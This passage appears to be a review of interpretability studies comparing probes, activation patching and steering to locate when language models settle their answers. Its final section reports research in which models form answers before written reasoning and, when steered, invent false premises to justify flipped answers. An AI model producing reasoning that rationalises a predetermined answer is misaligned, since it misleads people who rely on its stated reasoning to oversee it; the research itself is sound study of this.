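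Ma and Rui's success rates are also less certain than the difference they found between models. For the patch at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the rate varied from 40 to 90% across the five pairs of prompts, and an interval based on so few pairs is only a rough guide. A rhyming couplet is an unusually favourable case for planning, because the first line determines the sound of the ending and the form determines roughly where the ending will come.

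Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mismatch between probes and patches in ordinary stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. A small neural-network probe at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well in some models, including Llama-3-8B. But replacing the activations at that position, at every layer, with those from another run produced that run's animal less than 10% of the time in every model they patched. Information at other positions may have been enough to keep the original animal, or the model may not have chosen one yet. Many of the sentences would have suited almost any animal, so choosing one early would have helped little.

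## Is choosing an option the same event as choosing its letter?

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of France, lists "(A) Rome" and "(B) Paris", and ends with "Answer: (". The model has to select Paris and work out that its letter is B. Only "B" appears in the output, so a researcher who asks when the model decided its output could mean the choice of Paris or the choice of B.

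In ordinary prompts, the second option is always B, so we can't distinguish choosing the option from choosing its letter. If we relabel the options as "(B) Rome" and "(A) Paris", the correct answer, Paris, stays second but its letter changes from B to A.

### Heads that look up the letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this process in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the model scored 68% when they compared the probabilities of the letters and 65% when they compared those of the answer texts. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 32% on the texts but only 26% on the letters, which is about chance. The smaller model seems to have been able to identify some correct answers by their text but not by their letters.

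In the large model, 45 attention heads and feed-forward blocks together accounted for 80% of the direct support for the right letter. "Correct letter" heads, such as one in layer 40, attend from the last position to the right letter and copy it to the output. They depend on "content gatherer" heads, which attend from the last position to the text of the right option. The most prominent of these is in layer 24. So the model probably selects the content first and then looks up its letter.

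The correct letter heads seem to find the letter partly by its place in the list. When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, a simplified version of the heads' attention still recovered a third to a half of the lost performance. The rest of the mechanism appears to depend on the usual letters.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens and patching at the last position, and also found that middle-layer attention heads matter for predicting the letter. But *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) points out that the two studies intervened mainly at the last position. If the model selects an option earlier in the prompt, both studies could have missed it.

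### One probe, two answer keys

Wong and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset and 100 questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?"

The first probe read the line break after each option and predicted whether the model would choose that option. Its predictions were poor in the early layers and good from the middle layers onward. Without retraining, it also identified the right colour every time in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and layers 20 to 35 of Qwen.

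A second, four-way probe used positions after the whole list to predict which option the model would choose. At the final line break, it succeeded in the middle layers, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy stayed low until the later layers, then rose sharply.

The training prompts always listed A to D in order, so a probe trained to predict "A" could have learned to detect "first option" instead. To check, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters while keeping the texts in order. They then scored the same probe against two answer keys:

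| Where the probe reads | Scored on the winner's letter | Scored on the winner's place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Poor at every layer | Good in the middle layers |
| "Answer: (" | Nearly perfect in late layers | Poor near the output |

The probe had learned to detect the winning option's place in the list at the end of the list, and its letter just before the output. Researchers should therefore expect to find the selection of an option and the selection of its letter at different positions and layers, and both findings can be right. Using only ordinary prompts and reporting the first signal as the choice of "B" would be a mistake.

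The test doesn't show that the letter is absent at the end of the list. During training, the probe could use either the place or the letter, and it may have relied on whichever was easier to detect. A more direct test would be to train two new probes on shuffled prompts, one to predict places and the other to predict letters.

If the letter probe succeeded, that would be fairly good evidence that the model had matched the winner to its letter. A linear probe can't do the matching itself when the activation stores the winner's place and the order of the letters separately. With two options, the first is A under normal lettering and B under reversed lettering, and the second is the opposite. The probe can only add a score for the place to a score for the lettering, and no such sum gives the right letter in all four cases.

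### Swapping the letters or the contents

For their patching experiments, Wong and colleagues changed each prompt in one of two ways. This example uses one of their colour questions, where the right answer is white:

| Original | Letters swapped | Contents swapped |
|---|---|---|
| (A) white | (C) white | (A) black |
| (B) grey | (B) grey | (B) grey |
| (C) black | (A) black | (C) white |
| (D) brown | (D) brown | (D) brown |

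Both changes make C the right answer instead of A, but "white" changes position only when the contents are swapped. The original prompt was the donor, and the changed prompt was the recipient. The measure, faithfulness, is the normalised patching effect on the score for the donor's letter, so 0 means patching left that score unchanged and 1 means it brought the score to the donor's full value.

They first patched the activations at the line breaks after the two swapped options, replacing either the whole activation or only its component along the first probe's direction, which is a single number. They matched donor activations to positions either by content, so that the activation for "white" went to "white", or by letter, so that the activation for A went to A.

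| Patch | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, matched by content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe direction, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole activation, matched by content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole activation, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

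Wong and colleagues conclude that the feature along the probe's direction is tied to the letter, but the results would look much the same if it only marked an option as correct. White is correct in both prompts, so matching by content replaces one high score with another and should have little effect. Matching by letter gives the high score to black, which is option A in the recipient prompt, so the model will answer A if it selects black. The experiment is still good evidence that the model uses this correctness signal.

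We learn more about letters from the whole-activation patches. When we swap the letters and match options by content, each option keeps its text and place, so the donor and recipient activations differ mainly in the letter. This patch fully restored the score for A in Llama, even though the prompt itself labels white as C. The line break after an option therefore seems to store that option's letter in a form the model uses. But a model could store a letter with every option before it selects the one it will write.

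Wong and colleagues also patched the part of the activation that the four-way probe reads. This had almost no effect at the final line break or at "Answer", but the effect rose at the colon and became large at the opening bracket. If the signal at the final line break encodes the winner's place, the patch should have no effect there for prompts with swapped letters, because white is first in both prompts. Swapping the contents is a better test because it changes the winner's place, and the patch still had almost no effect at the line break.

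The model may instead gather its answer from the line breaks after the individual options, where patches did have an effect. Wong and colleagues describe the model as committing to an option before the prompt asks for an answer. Their probe can decode the winning option by then, but the patches don't show that the model relies on that signal or that its choice could no longer change.

### The same judgement in different words

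In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) separated a judgement from the word that expresses it. They gave models worked examples, such as pairs of sentences labelled "true" if the first implied the second and "false" if it didn't. Other prompts used the same task but replaced "true" with "cat" and "false" with "dog".

Suppose the donor run would answer "true" and the recipient run, on a different pair of sentences, would answer "dog". Copying the donor's activation at the last position into the recipient run has three informative outcomes:

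- "dog" means that the patch had no effect on the answer.
- "cat" means that it carried over the donor's judgement, which later layers put into the recipient's words.
- "true" means that it carried over the donor's word.

Gemma-7B mostly answered "dog" after patches up to layer 17. Patches at layers 18 to 20 flipped the answer to "cat" at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings, and "true" gradually took over from layer 21. On the same task, patches produced this mixed answer at layers 15 to 19 of Mistral-7B, 24 to 29 of Gemma-2-27B and 34 to 52 of Llama-3.1-70B. Tao and colleagues found similar patterns when models judged film reviews and sorted news by topic, although the effective range of layers was sometimes narrower for news.

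The donor's activation might carry only the two sentences, leaving the recipient's later layers to judge them. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the donor a different task, such as distinguishing government documents from fiction, while the recipient still judged implication. Both tasks used the answers "true" and "false". Patches began to transfer the donor's answer at about the same layers as before, even though the recipient's prompt didn't contain the donor's task, so the judgement was probably already in the activation. However, the results varied more between tasks, and the activation could in principle carry both the task and the sentences, which would still leave the judgement to the recipient's later layers.

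Probes gave similar results. Tao and colleagues trained one at each layer of Gemma-7B on "true"/"false" prompts. When tested with other label words, the probes worked well at layers 15 to 20 but fell to chance in the last eight layers. On the original prompts, accuracy kept rising throughout, so testing on those prompts alone would not have shown that the later probes detected a word rather than a judgement.

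### When a probe is right and the answer is wrong

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) argue that a model can represent the right answer but fail to express it. They trained linear probes on questions whose evidence agrees with common sense and tested them on 80 whose evidence contradicts it, such as a question about a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes recovered the right causal direction at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes/no answers were right only 35 to 52.5% of the time.

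A control with random labels for each type of cause and effect made it unlikely that the probes had memorised those types. But Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the direction they probed for was partly confounded with the format of the question. When they wrote cleaner questions to separate direct causes from shared causes and correlations, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's yes/no answers were both always correct, so the gap between them disappeared. Probes trained on one wording also averaged only 67% accuracy on other wordings.

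To test whether an internal direction controlled the answer, they tried changing a single number in Qwen2.5-7B. They compared activations for pairs of questions that reversed cause and effect, and took the main direction v along which the pairs differed. The patch sets an activation's component along v to a chosen value α*:

patched h = h + (α* − v·h)v

They set α* to the average for commonsense questions, then to two standard deviations above it. As controls, they patched the component along a direction from nonsense questions and along a random direction. Accuracy was 50% without a patch and 49–51% with any of the patches.

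Accuracy was a poor measure for this test because every question received the same value, but the right answer was "yes" for 47.5% of them. Even if v completely controlled the answer, the patch would push every answer the same way and leave accuracy near 50%. The share of "yes" answers is more informative, and it rose only from 67.5% to 71.3% after the largest push. This suggests that v has little control over the answer, but v is not the probe's own direction, and Ding and Zhang made the edit at the last layer, while the probe for this model did best at layer 8.

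Removing v altogether had a much larger effect, cutting the difference between the model's outputs for paired questions by 96%. Removing the direction from nonsense questions cut it by 32%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. So v matters for how the outputs differ at the last layer, but this doesn't show that v represents the right answer.

Ding and Zhang got a more striking result by replacing the whole activation. They took 42 questions the model got wrong and patched in activations from commonsense questions it got right. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 for random donors and none when they reinserted the question's own activation. But this patch was also at the last layer, which Tao and colleagues left out because swapping the last position there amounts to replacing the output token. The patch may simply have copied the donor's "yes" or "no", which would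 help whenever both questions had the same correct answer.

Comparing answer formats provides better evidence that the model can use the unusual facts. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right causal arrow 98.8% of the time when it picked between A and B, but was right only 26.3% of the time when asked a yes/no question about whether one thing caused the other. In Ding and Zhang's analysis of the answer probabilities, the right arrow was always option A, so a preference for A could have inflated the score. But when they relabelled "yes" and "no" as A and B, with A again always right, accuracy stayed below 40%, so a general preference for A can't be the whole explanation. The model can therefore get the causal direction right under some prompts, but this doesn't show that it selected the right answer in the yes/no runs and then failed to say it.

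## Why is the best layer for reading an answer often a poor layer for changing it?

Several studies from 2026 tested whether a model relies on information most at the layer where a probe reads it best, and most found that the two layers differ. This matters for steering because people often choose to edit the layer where a probe scores highest. Some of the reasons for the difference have to do with how the model works, and others only with the kind of edit.

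### Two peaks in one model

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the best layer for reading with the best layer for steering in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained linear probes to recognise five emotions in the input. To steer the models, they took the difference between the average activations for an emotional and a neutral input, and removed its components along the two directions in which activations vary most. They scaled the result to 12% of each activation's length and added it while the model was writing. A separate classifier then estimated how joyful the text was.

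In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose layers run from 0 to 27, the probes did best at layer 27. Steering towards joy on 30 neutral prompts gave these results:

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy (95% interval) | Same push in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 (−0.08 to 0.13) | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 (0.00 to 0.31) | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 (0.39 to 0.69) | −0.10 |

At the best layer for reading, the push did no better than a random one. The paper's main result, a 26-fold difference, compares the push at this one layer with pushes at four layers. Comparing single layers gives a ratio of about 7, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. More convincing evidence comes from a sweep with 100 generations per layer, in which steering worked best at layer 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness, and did almost nothing in layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27.

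The best layers also differed in the other two models:

| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The last column gives the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect. All three are positive, so layers that are good for reading tend to be somewhat better for steering, even though the two peaks are 7 to 10 layers apart. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count either a correlation below 0.30 or a gap of at least five layers as a dissociation, and the models met only the second criterion.

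The paper recommends steering about half to three-quarters of the way through a model, regardless of the probe results. Three models are weak evidence for that rule, especially as one of them, MiniCPM, hardly responded. Steering it towards joy at four layers, including layer 18, raised the probability of joy by only 0.02, so its steering peak at layer 19 may not mean much.

The two measurements also differ because the probes read the emotion in the input, while steering changed the emotion in the output. A model could represent the mood of a photograph most clearly at a layer that has little effect on the words it produces.

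### When the probe's ranking helps

The evidence from speech-recognition models is more mixed. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied three 24-layer models that make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. They probed every layer for the speaker's sex, age and accent, then pushed the activations of the group with more errors towards those of the group with fewer.

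One study ranked each model's layers by probe accuracy and by how much steering reduced errors. For speakers' sex in the Whisper model, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.00 when steering followed the difference between group averages and −0.29 when it followed the probe's direction. The probe did best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in the HuBERT model, the correlation reached 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent (13 and 12).

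These rankings are uncertain because the benefits were so small. In 22 follow-up runs with the most promising settings and some controls, steering never reduced the share of wrong words by as much as 0.7 percentage points. The model also doesn't output the speaker's age, so there was little reason to expect the layers where age is easiest to read to match those that determine the words.

An edit can change a probe's reading almost completely without improving the output. In one failed run, Bourrel and colleagues took Wav2Vec2's layer 4 representations of men's recordings and pushed them along the probe's direction. The share that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 8% to 99.9%, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

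### Why a probe's direction can make a poor push

Part of the explanation is geometric. The direction that best cancels noise for a probe may be one that the later layers ignore.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y. When the model goes on to answer "no", the average activation is (0, 0), and when it answers "yes", the average is (4, 2). Within each group, x has a variance of 5, y has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 3, so the two usually rise and fall together. If both groups are normally distributed, the best linear probe has weights equal to the inverse covariance times the mean difference:

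Σ = [5, 3; 3, 2]

Σ⁻¹ = [2, −3; −3, 5]

w = Σ⁻¹(4, 2) = (2, −2)

With enough data, logistic regression approaches the same direction. The probe therefore computes x − y, which cancels much of the shared noise. It is right 84% of the time, compared with 80% for a probe along the mean difference.

Now take the average "no" activation and edit it until the probe gives the reading of an average "yes", which requires x − y to rise from 0 to 2. There are two obvious ways to do it:

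| Push | New activation | Change in x − y | Change in x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the probe's weights | (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| Along the mean difference | (4, 2) | 2 | 6 |

If the later layers respond to x + y when they combine this activation with information from other positions, the first push doesn't change the output. It also creates an unusual activation, because x and y normally move together and this push moves them apart. The second push produces exactly the average "yes" activation.

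The mean difference is a safer choice, but it can still fail. If the later layers responded to x − 2y, moving by (4, 2) would not change the output. The mean difference also includes everything else that tends to accompany a "yes", such as the topic of the question.

Real probes do differ from mean differences in this way. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) used both methods to sort mistakes in medical exam answers into three types. The two methods produced clearly different directions but scored almost the same, 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

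The geometry may also explain some of the results in *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which always steered along a probe's weights. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. By training step 1,000, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model (an AUC of at least 0.99). Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It made answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one.

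According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, meaning earlier in training, not in earlier layers. In these tests, the representations hardly became causal at all. With 48 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two results beyond Xun's cut-off, so chance is enough to explain the single success.

It's also doubtful that the early probes were reading an answer. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.52). The probe was probably inferring the answer from something in the prompt, just as a probe can add two copied operands. By the end of training, the model's own AUC had reached 0.91, but steering along the probe's direction still had no effect.

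Over the same period, the activations' typical size along that direction grew by up to 57 times. Pushing the activations along it still had little effect on the later layers, as in the example where those layers did not use x − y. Xun suggests choosing directions by their causal effect instead of their readability.

But a better direction doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues used mean differences at every layer, so the gap between layers 18 and 27 can't come from using a probe's weights as the direction. Liu tried 29 ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B away from mistakes in which it reasons its way to a wrong answer on a question it usually gets right. None measurably changed accuracy on 1,273 questions, although the same code successfully steered the model to refuse requests.

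Liu found that 88% of the direction for this mistake overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers. Pushing along that shared direction cut accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. A simpler obstacle is that the same vector was used for every question, so it couldn't indicate that the right option was B in one case and D in another. The signal was also weak, since the probe was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always giving the more common label.

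### Too early or too late

Pushing a model's activations can also fail because the push comes at a layer where the model isn't using the information yet. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) studied sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. They wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25% of questions about the "promised" type correctly, while a probe on its activations was right 90% of the time.

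They first steered this model at the probe's best layer, using both the probe's weights and the mean difference. Neither direction corrected any of the 18 wrong answers at any strength. They then tried patching the activations at the two names and the verb with those from another sentence. To measure the benefit, they took the share of errors corrected by donors that the model had answered correctly and subtracted the share corrected by donors it had answered wrongly:

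| Model | Best probe layer | Best patching layer | Net share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 9 | 24% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18 | 18–20 | 21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 16 | 26 | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 17 | 27 | 19% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that training a model to follow instructions moves the usable form of the information about ten layers later, while a probe can still read it at the earlier layer. That would explain why steering at layer 16 failed. But they didn't steer at layer 26, so steering may have failed because of the layer or because of the kind of edit. They also began patching at each probe's best layer, so they would have missed any earlier layer where patches worked even better. The close match in the first two models may therefore be partly due to where the search started.

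The probe in the smaller Instruct model may not have been reading who leaves. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs absent from the training data, accuracy on the "promised" type fell by at least 30 percentage points in every model except the largest. The probes had apparently learned which verbs go with which answer, and there is no reason to expect that pushing activations along a direction that separates "promised" from "told" would correct a mistake about John.

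The probe passed this test in Qwen3-14B Instruct, where its accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%. This result is therefore the clearest case of information that a probe can read well before the model uses it. But the model got only about five of the 24 relevant questions wrong, so there were very few errors to correct.

Edits can also come too late, because changing the original has little effect once attention has copied the information to another position. This happens with the rhyme word in Gemma-3-27B after layer 30. Wang and colleagues explain their emotion results similarly, arguing that steering works while the representation is stable but the output word is not yet fixed. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering had its largest effect at layer 19 when they combined the emotions. Probe accuracy came within 5% of its maximum at layer 20, and the logit lens first ranked the emotion word among the top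 50 tokens at layer 23.

A large enough push at layer 27 towards the output vector for "happy" would still change the output. The layer is "too late" in the sense that no later layers remain to turn a general push towards joy into suitable wording.

Wang and colleagues combine the two ideas in a formula:

steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The first factor requires the information to be present, and the second requires enough later layers to act on the edit. The formula gives the correct steering peak for Qwen2.5-Omni, but is off by one layer for Phi-4 and nine for MiniCPM. Even the exact match is weak evidence for the formula, because θ and τ were chosen separately for each model to match a single peak.

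### Steering where the logit lens finds nothing

A layer can also be good for changing an answer but poor for reading it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To make one for naming capitals, Nadaf ran prompts containing 15 correct country–capital pairs and prompts containing 15 incorrect ones, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt such as "The capital of France is" can have much of the effect that examples would have.

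Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models and compared steering with the logit lens. Steering counted as working if accuracy exceeded 10%. The answer counted as readable if, at some layer, the lens ranked the right token in the top ten in more than 10% of cases.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't read the answer | 10 | 1 |

Information could be decoded but not steered in only 3 of the 72 cases, all in Mistral models. The reverse was most striking when Llama-3.1-8B named capitals. A vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens decoded it in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

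The studies in which probes succeed and steering fails seem to contradict this because they looked for something different. A function vector probably determines what the model does with the country, and the later layers then produce the capital. In Nadaf's Llama models, the vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers were readable with the lens only at layers 28 to 32. Reading the vectors themselves with the output layer mostly gave nonsense. Similarly, Variengien and Winsor's patches carried over a question several layers before they carried over an answer. A trained probe might well detect the task at layer 4, even though the capital isn't there yet.

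The comparison is also less direct because Nadaf ran the lens on prompts without the function vector. On those prompts, Llama named only 8% of the capitals correctly, so there was usually no right answer for the lens to find.

When Nadaf repeated the lens reading with the steering vector added, the lens still found the right capital in at most 7.8% of cases. This is odd, because at the final layer the lens gives the model's actual scores for the next token. The steering and lens tests must have measured different things. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens reading counted only if it found the answer's first token immediately. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would therefore pass the steering test but could fail the lens test.

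A later version of *Steerable but Not Decodable* tried stronger readers. A simplified tuned lens recovered the answer in one of 14 cases that the logit lens had missed. A small neural-network probe recovered it in five of ten. None of the readers recovered it in the other five, as we would expect if the model hadn't worked out the answer without the vector.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

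These studies all compare steering with some way of reading activations. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether a causal method is better at finding the place to edit. They studied causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used to locate factual recall in the middle feed-forward blocks.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced individual facts, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then rewrote them by changing the weights of the feed-forward blocks at different layers. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer was almost unrelated to how well edits worked there, although edits should work best where the effect is strongest if tracing reveals where a fact is stored. The choice of layer predicted edit success well by itself, and adding the tracing result barely improved the prediction.

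Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where restoring an activation brings a fact back, while editing shows where new weights can override the fact, which can happen in more places. Editing a block before the usual site can supply a new fact that later layers use, and editing a block after it can override what earlier blocks wrote. The main exception was an editing task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the original answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing results helped predict editing success on that task, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

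Liu cites this result as a precursor to the gap between decoding and steering. The result is arguably more troubling than that gap, because causal tracing intervenes on the model rather than only reading its states. Even showing that a state affects the output may not be enough to find the best weights to edit.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) is more optimistic. It distinguishes methods that look for components whose activations preserve the output, such as causal tracing, from work that identifies how the model retrieves a fact. Edits to the components that retrieve facts about a subject held up better when prompts were reworded and were harder to reverse with further training. Localisation may therefore help if it identifies a mechanism and if edits are also tested for how well they last.

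Steering changes activations, not weights, so the findings on weight editing may not carry over to it. For steering, choosing components by their causal effect does seem to work better than choosing them with probes. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026), Sankaranarayanan and colleagues collect pairs of contrasting long answers, such as one in verse and one in prose, estimate how much each attention head contributes to the difference, and steer the heads with the largest effects. In tests on refusal, flattery and writing style, this worked better than choosing heads with probes when only a small set of heads was steered.

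Rhyming gives a similar result for layers, since steering the line break in Gemma-3-27B worked well at about the same depth as patching it.

Nadaf's experiments are a counterexample. Patching between runs with two different function vectors had its strongest effects at layers 12 to 18 of the Llama models, while adding a vector worked best at layers 2 to 8. Nadaf describes the two ranges as overlapping substantially, but for Llama they don't overlap.

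A vector added after layer 4 stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, so a component at layer 15 can still respond to it. Successful steering at layer 4 therefore shows only that something later in the network responds to the vector. The layer at which steering stops working is often more informative. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy worked at layer 18 but had almost no effect from layer 25 onward, which suggests that the layers that respond to this vector lie mostly in between.

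Even a strong effect from a small edit may be weak evidence of where a model's output is decided. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch searched for the best possible edit at a given set of sites in a model, and found that edits at randomly chosen sites could work as well as retraining the whole model. A researcher who had optimised an edit only at the sites suggested by a probe would have seen a large effect and could easily have taken it as confirmation that the probe had found the right sites.

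## Is the answer settled before the written reasoning begins?

A model that reasons in writing may settle its answer by the end of the prompt and then write reasoning to fit, or its answer may remain open to change at any word of the reasoning. Probes can often predict the final answer before the reasoning starts, and steering can change that answer, but the model may still need the reasoning to reach it.

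### A probe before the first word of reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a short logic puzzle, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". "Yes" and "no" appeared as options A and B in random order, so a probe had to predict the content of the answer rather than its letter.

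The researchers built difference-of-means probes from the activations at that final colon, using 500 questions per task, and tested them on 500 more. The table gives the range of AUCs for each model's best layer, with accuracy averaged over the five models:

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78% | 80% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 86% | 86% |
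| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69% | 78% |

Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes do worst on logical deduction because the models work out those answers while reasoning. That fits the contrast with the first two tasks, but reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the probes did much better. Within logical deduction, the probes did better on the model that reasoning helped more. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 percentage points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time, and answers that are close to guesses are hard to predict no matter when the model settles on them.

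A high AUC may also come from clues in the question itself. One anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A probe that detects a modern device and a wartime setting can predict "yes" from those two facts. An input-only baseline would show how much of the AUC comes from such clues.

### What happens without the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the models needed their reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In a second test, they had GPT-5 make small changes to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. These four cases show how little the probe's AUC reveals about the outcome:

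| Model and task | Probe AUC | Answers changed, no reasoning | Answers changed, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, social acceptability | 0.998 | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, anachronisms | 1.000 | 6% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sports | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, logical deduction | 0.690 | 0% | 30% |

The answer looks settled on every measure only in the first case. In the second, the model didn't need its reasoning, but it usually followed wrong reasoning when given some. In the third, the probe predicted the answer well, but half the answers changed when the reasoning was missing. In the fourth, the probe predicted poorly, but the answer never changed, perhaps because the model computed it at the tokens after the ellipsis.

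Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. The paper takes this as evidence that the models form answers before reasoning but hold them "defeasibly", so contrary reasoning can overturn them. This is a weaker claim than that the answer is settled. It is also unclear how often the models would overturn an early answer in practice, because they would rarely write GPT-5's misleading reasoning themselves.

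### A push at every word

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding it to the activations at the layer where the probe did best. They used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer at up to ten strengths. For comparison, they also added random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction.

Pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing in random directions for every model and task, and the difference was largest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Random pushes affected these two models less than the smaller ones, but pushes along the probe's direction did not affect them more. Strong random pushes generally flipped up to about half the answers, as we would expect if the model had started answering at random. The strongest pushes often left no readable answer.

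After an intervention flipped its answer, a model sometimes invented facts to support the new one. In one example, one model correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

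GPT-5-mini sorted the flipped responses into types. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, 47 as having false premises that supported the conclusion, and 40 as having true premises that didn't support it. To check its consistency, the researchers had it sort the sample again, and it gave 81.5% of the responses the same label.

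None of this shows that the push changed an earlier commitment. The researchers added the vector at every token that the model generated, including the answer, but not at the colon where the probe had found its signal. That activation stayed exactly as it was. The flips could have come about in at least two other ways:

- The push changed the reasoning, and the model drew its answer from the changed text. The invented fact about Messi fits this explanation, because it supports the new answer.
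- The push acted directly on the answer as the model wrote it. This would explain the cases in which the reasoning was right but the conclusion contradicted it.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and say that distinguishing it from an edited commitment would require stopping the push before the answer. They argue that this uncertainty is about where the push acts, not what the direction represents. They computed the direction only from activations before the reasoning, and pushing along it changed the content of the reasoning as well as the answer. In some models, the logit lens also linked the direction to relevant words, such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions. They conclude that a meaningful direction that can affect the answer exists before the reasoning, but leave open whether steering edits a commitment.

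This conclusion is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim of "pre-committed answers" in the paper's subtitle. A direction for "impossible" could represent a first impression of the sentence, which the model then checks. A more direct test would change only the activation at the colon and let the model reason without further intervention.

The same method had little success with GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The probes did worse than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did on every task, including anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on their written reasoning. The architecture could also be responsible, since GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Esakkiraja and colleagues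 left GPT-OSS out of their steering experiments because they thought this design required a different technique.

### Deciding to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two other models trained to reason, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. For each question from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, the models had to decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Before the first word of reasoning, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

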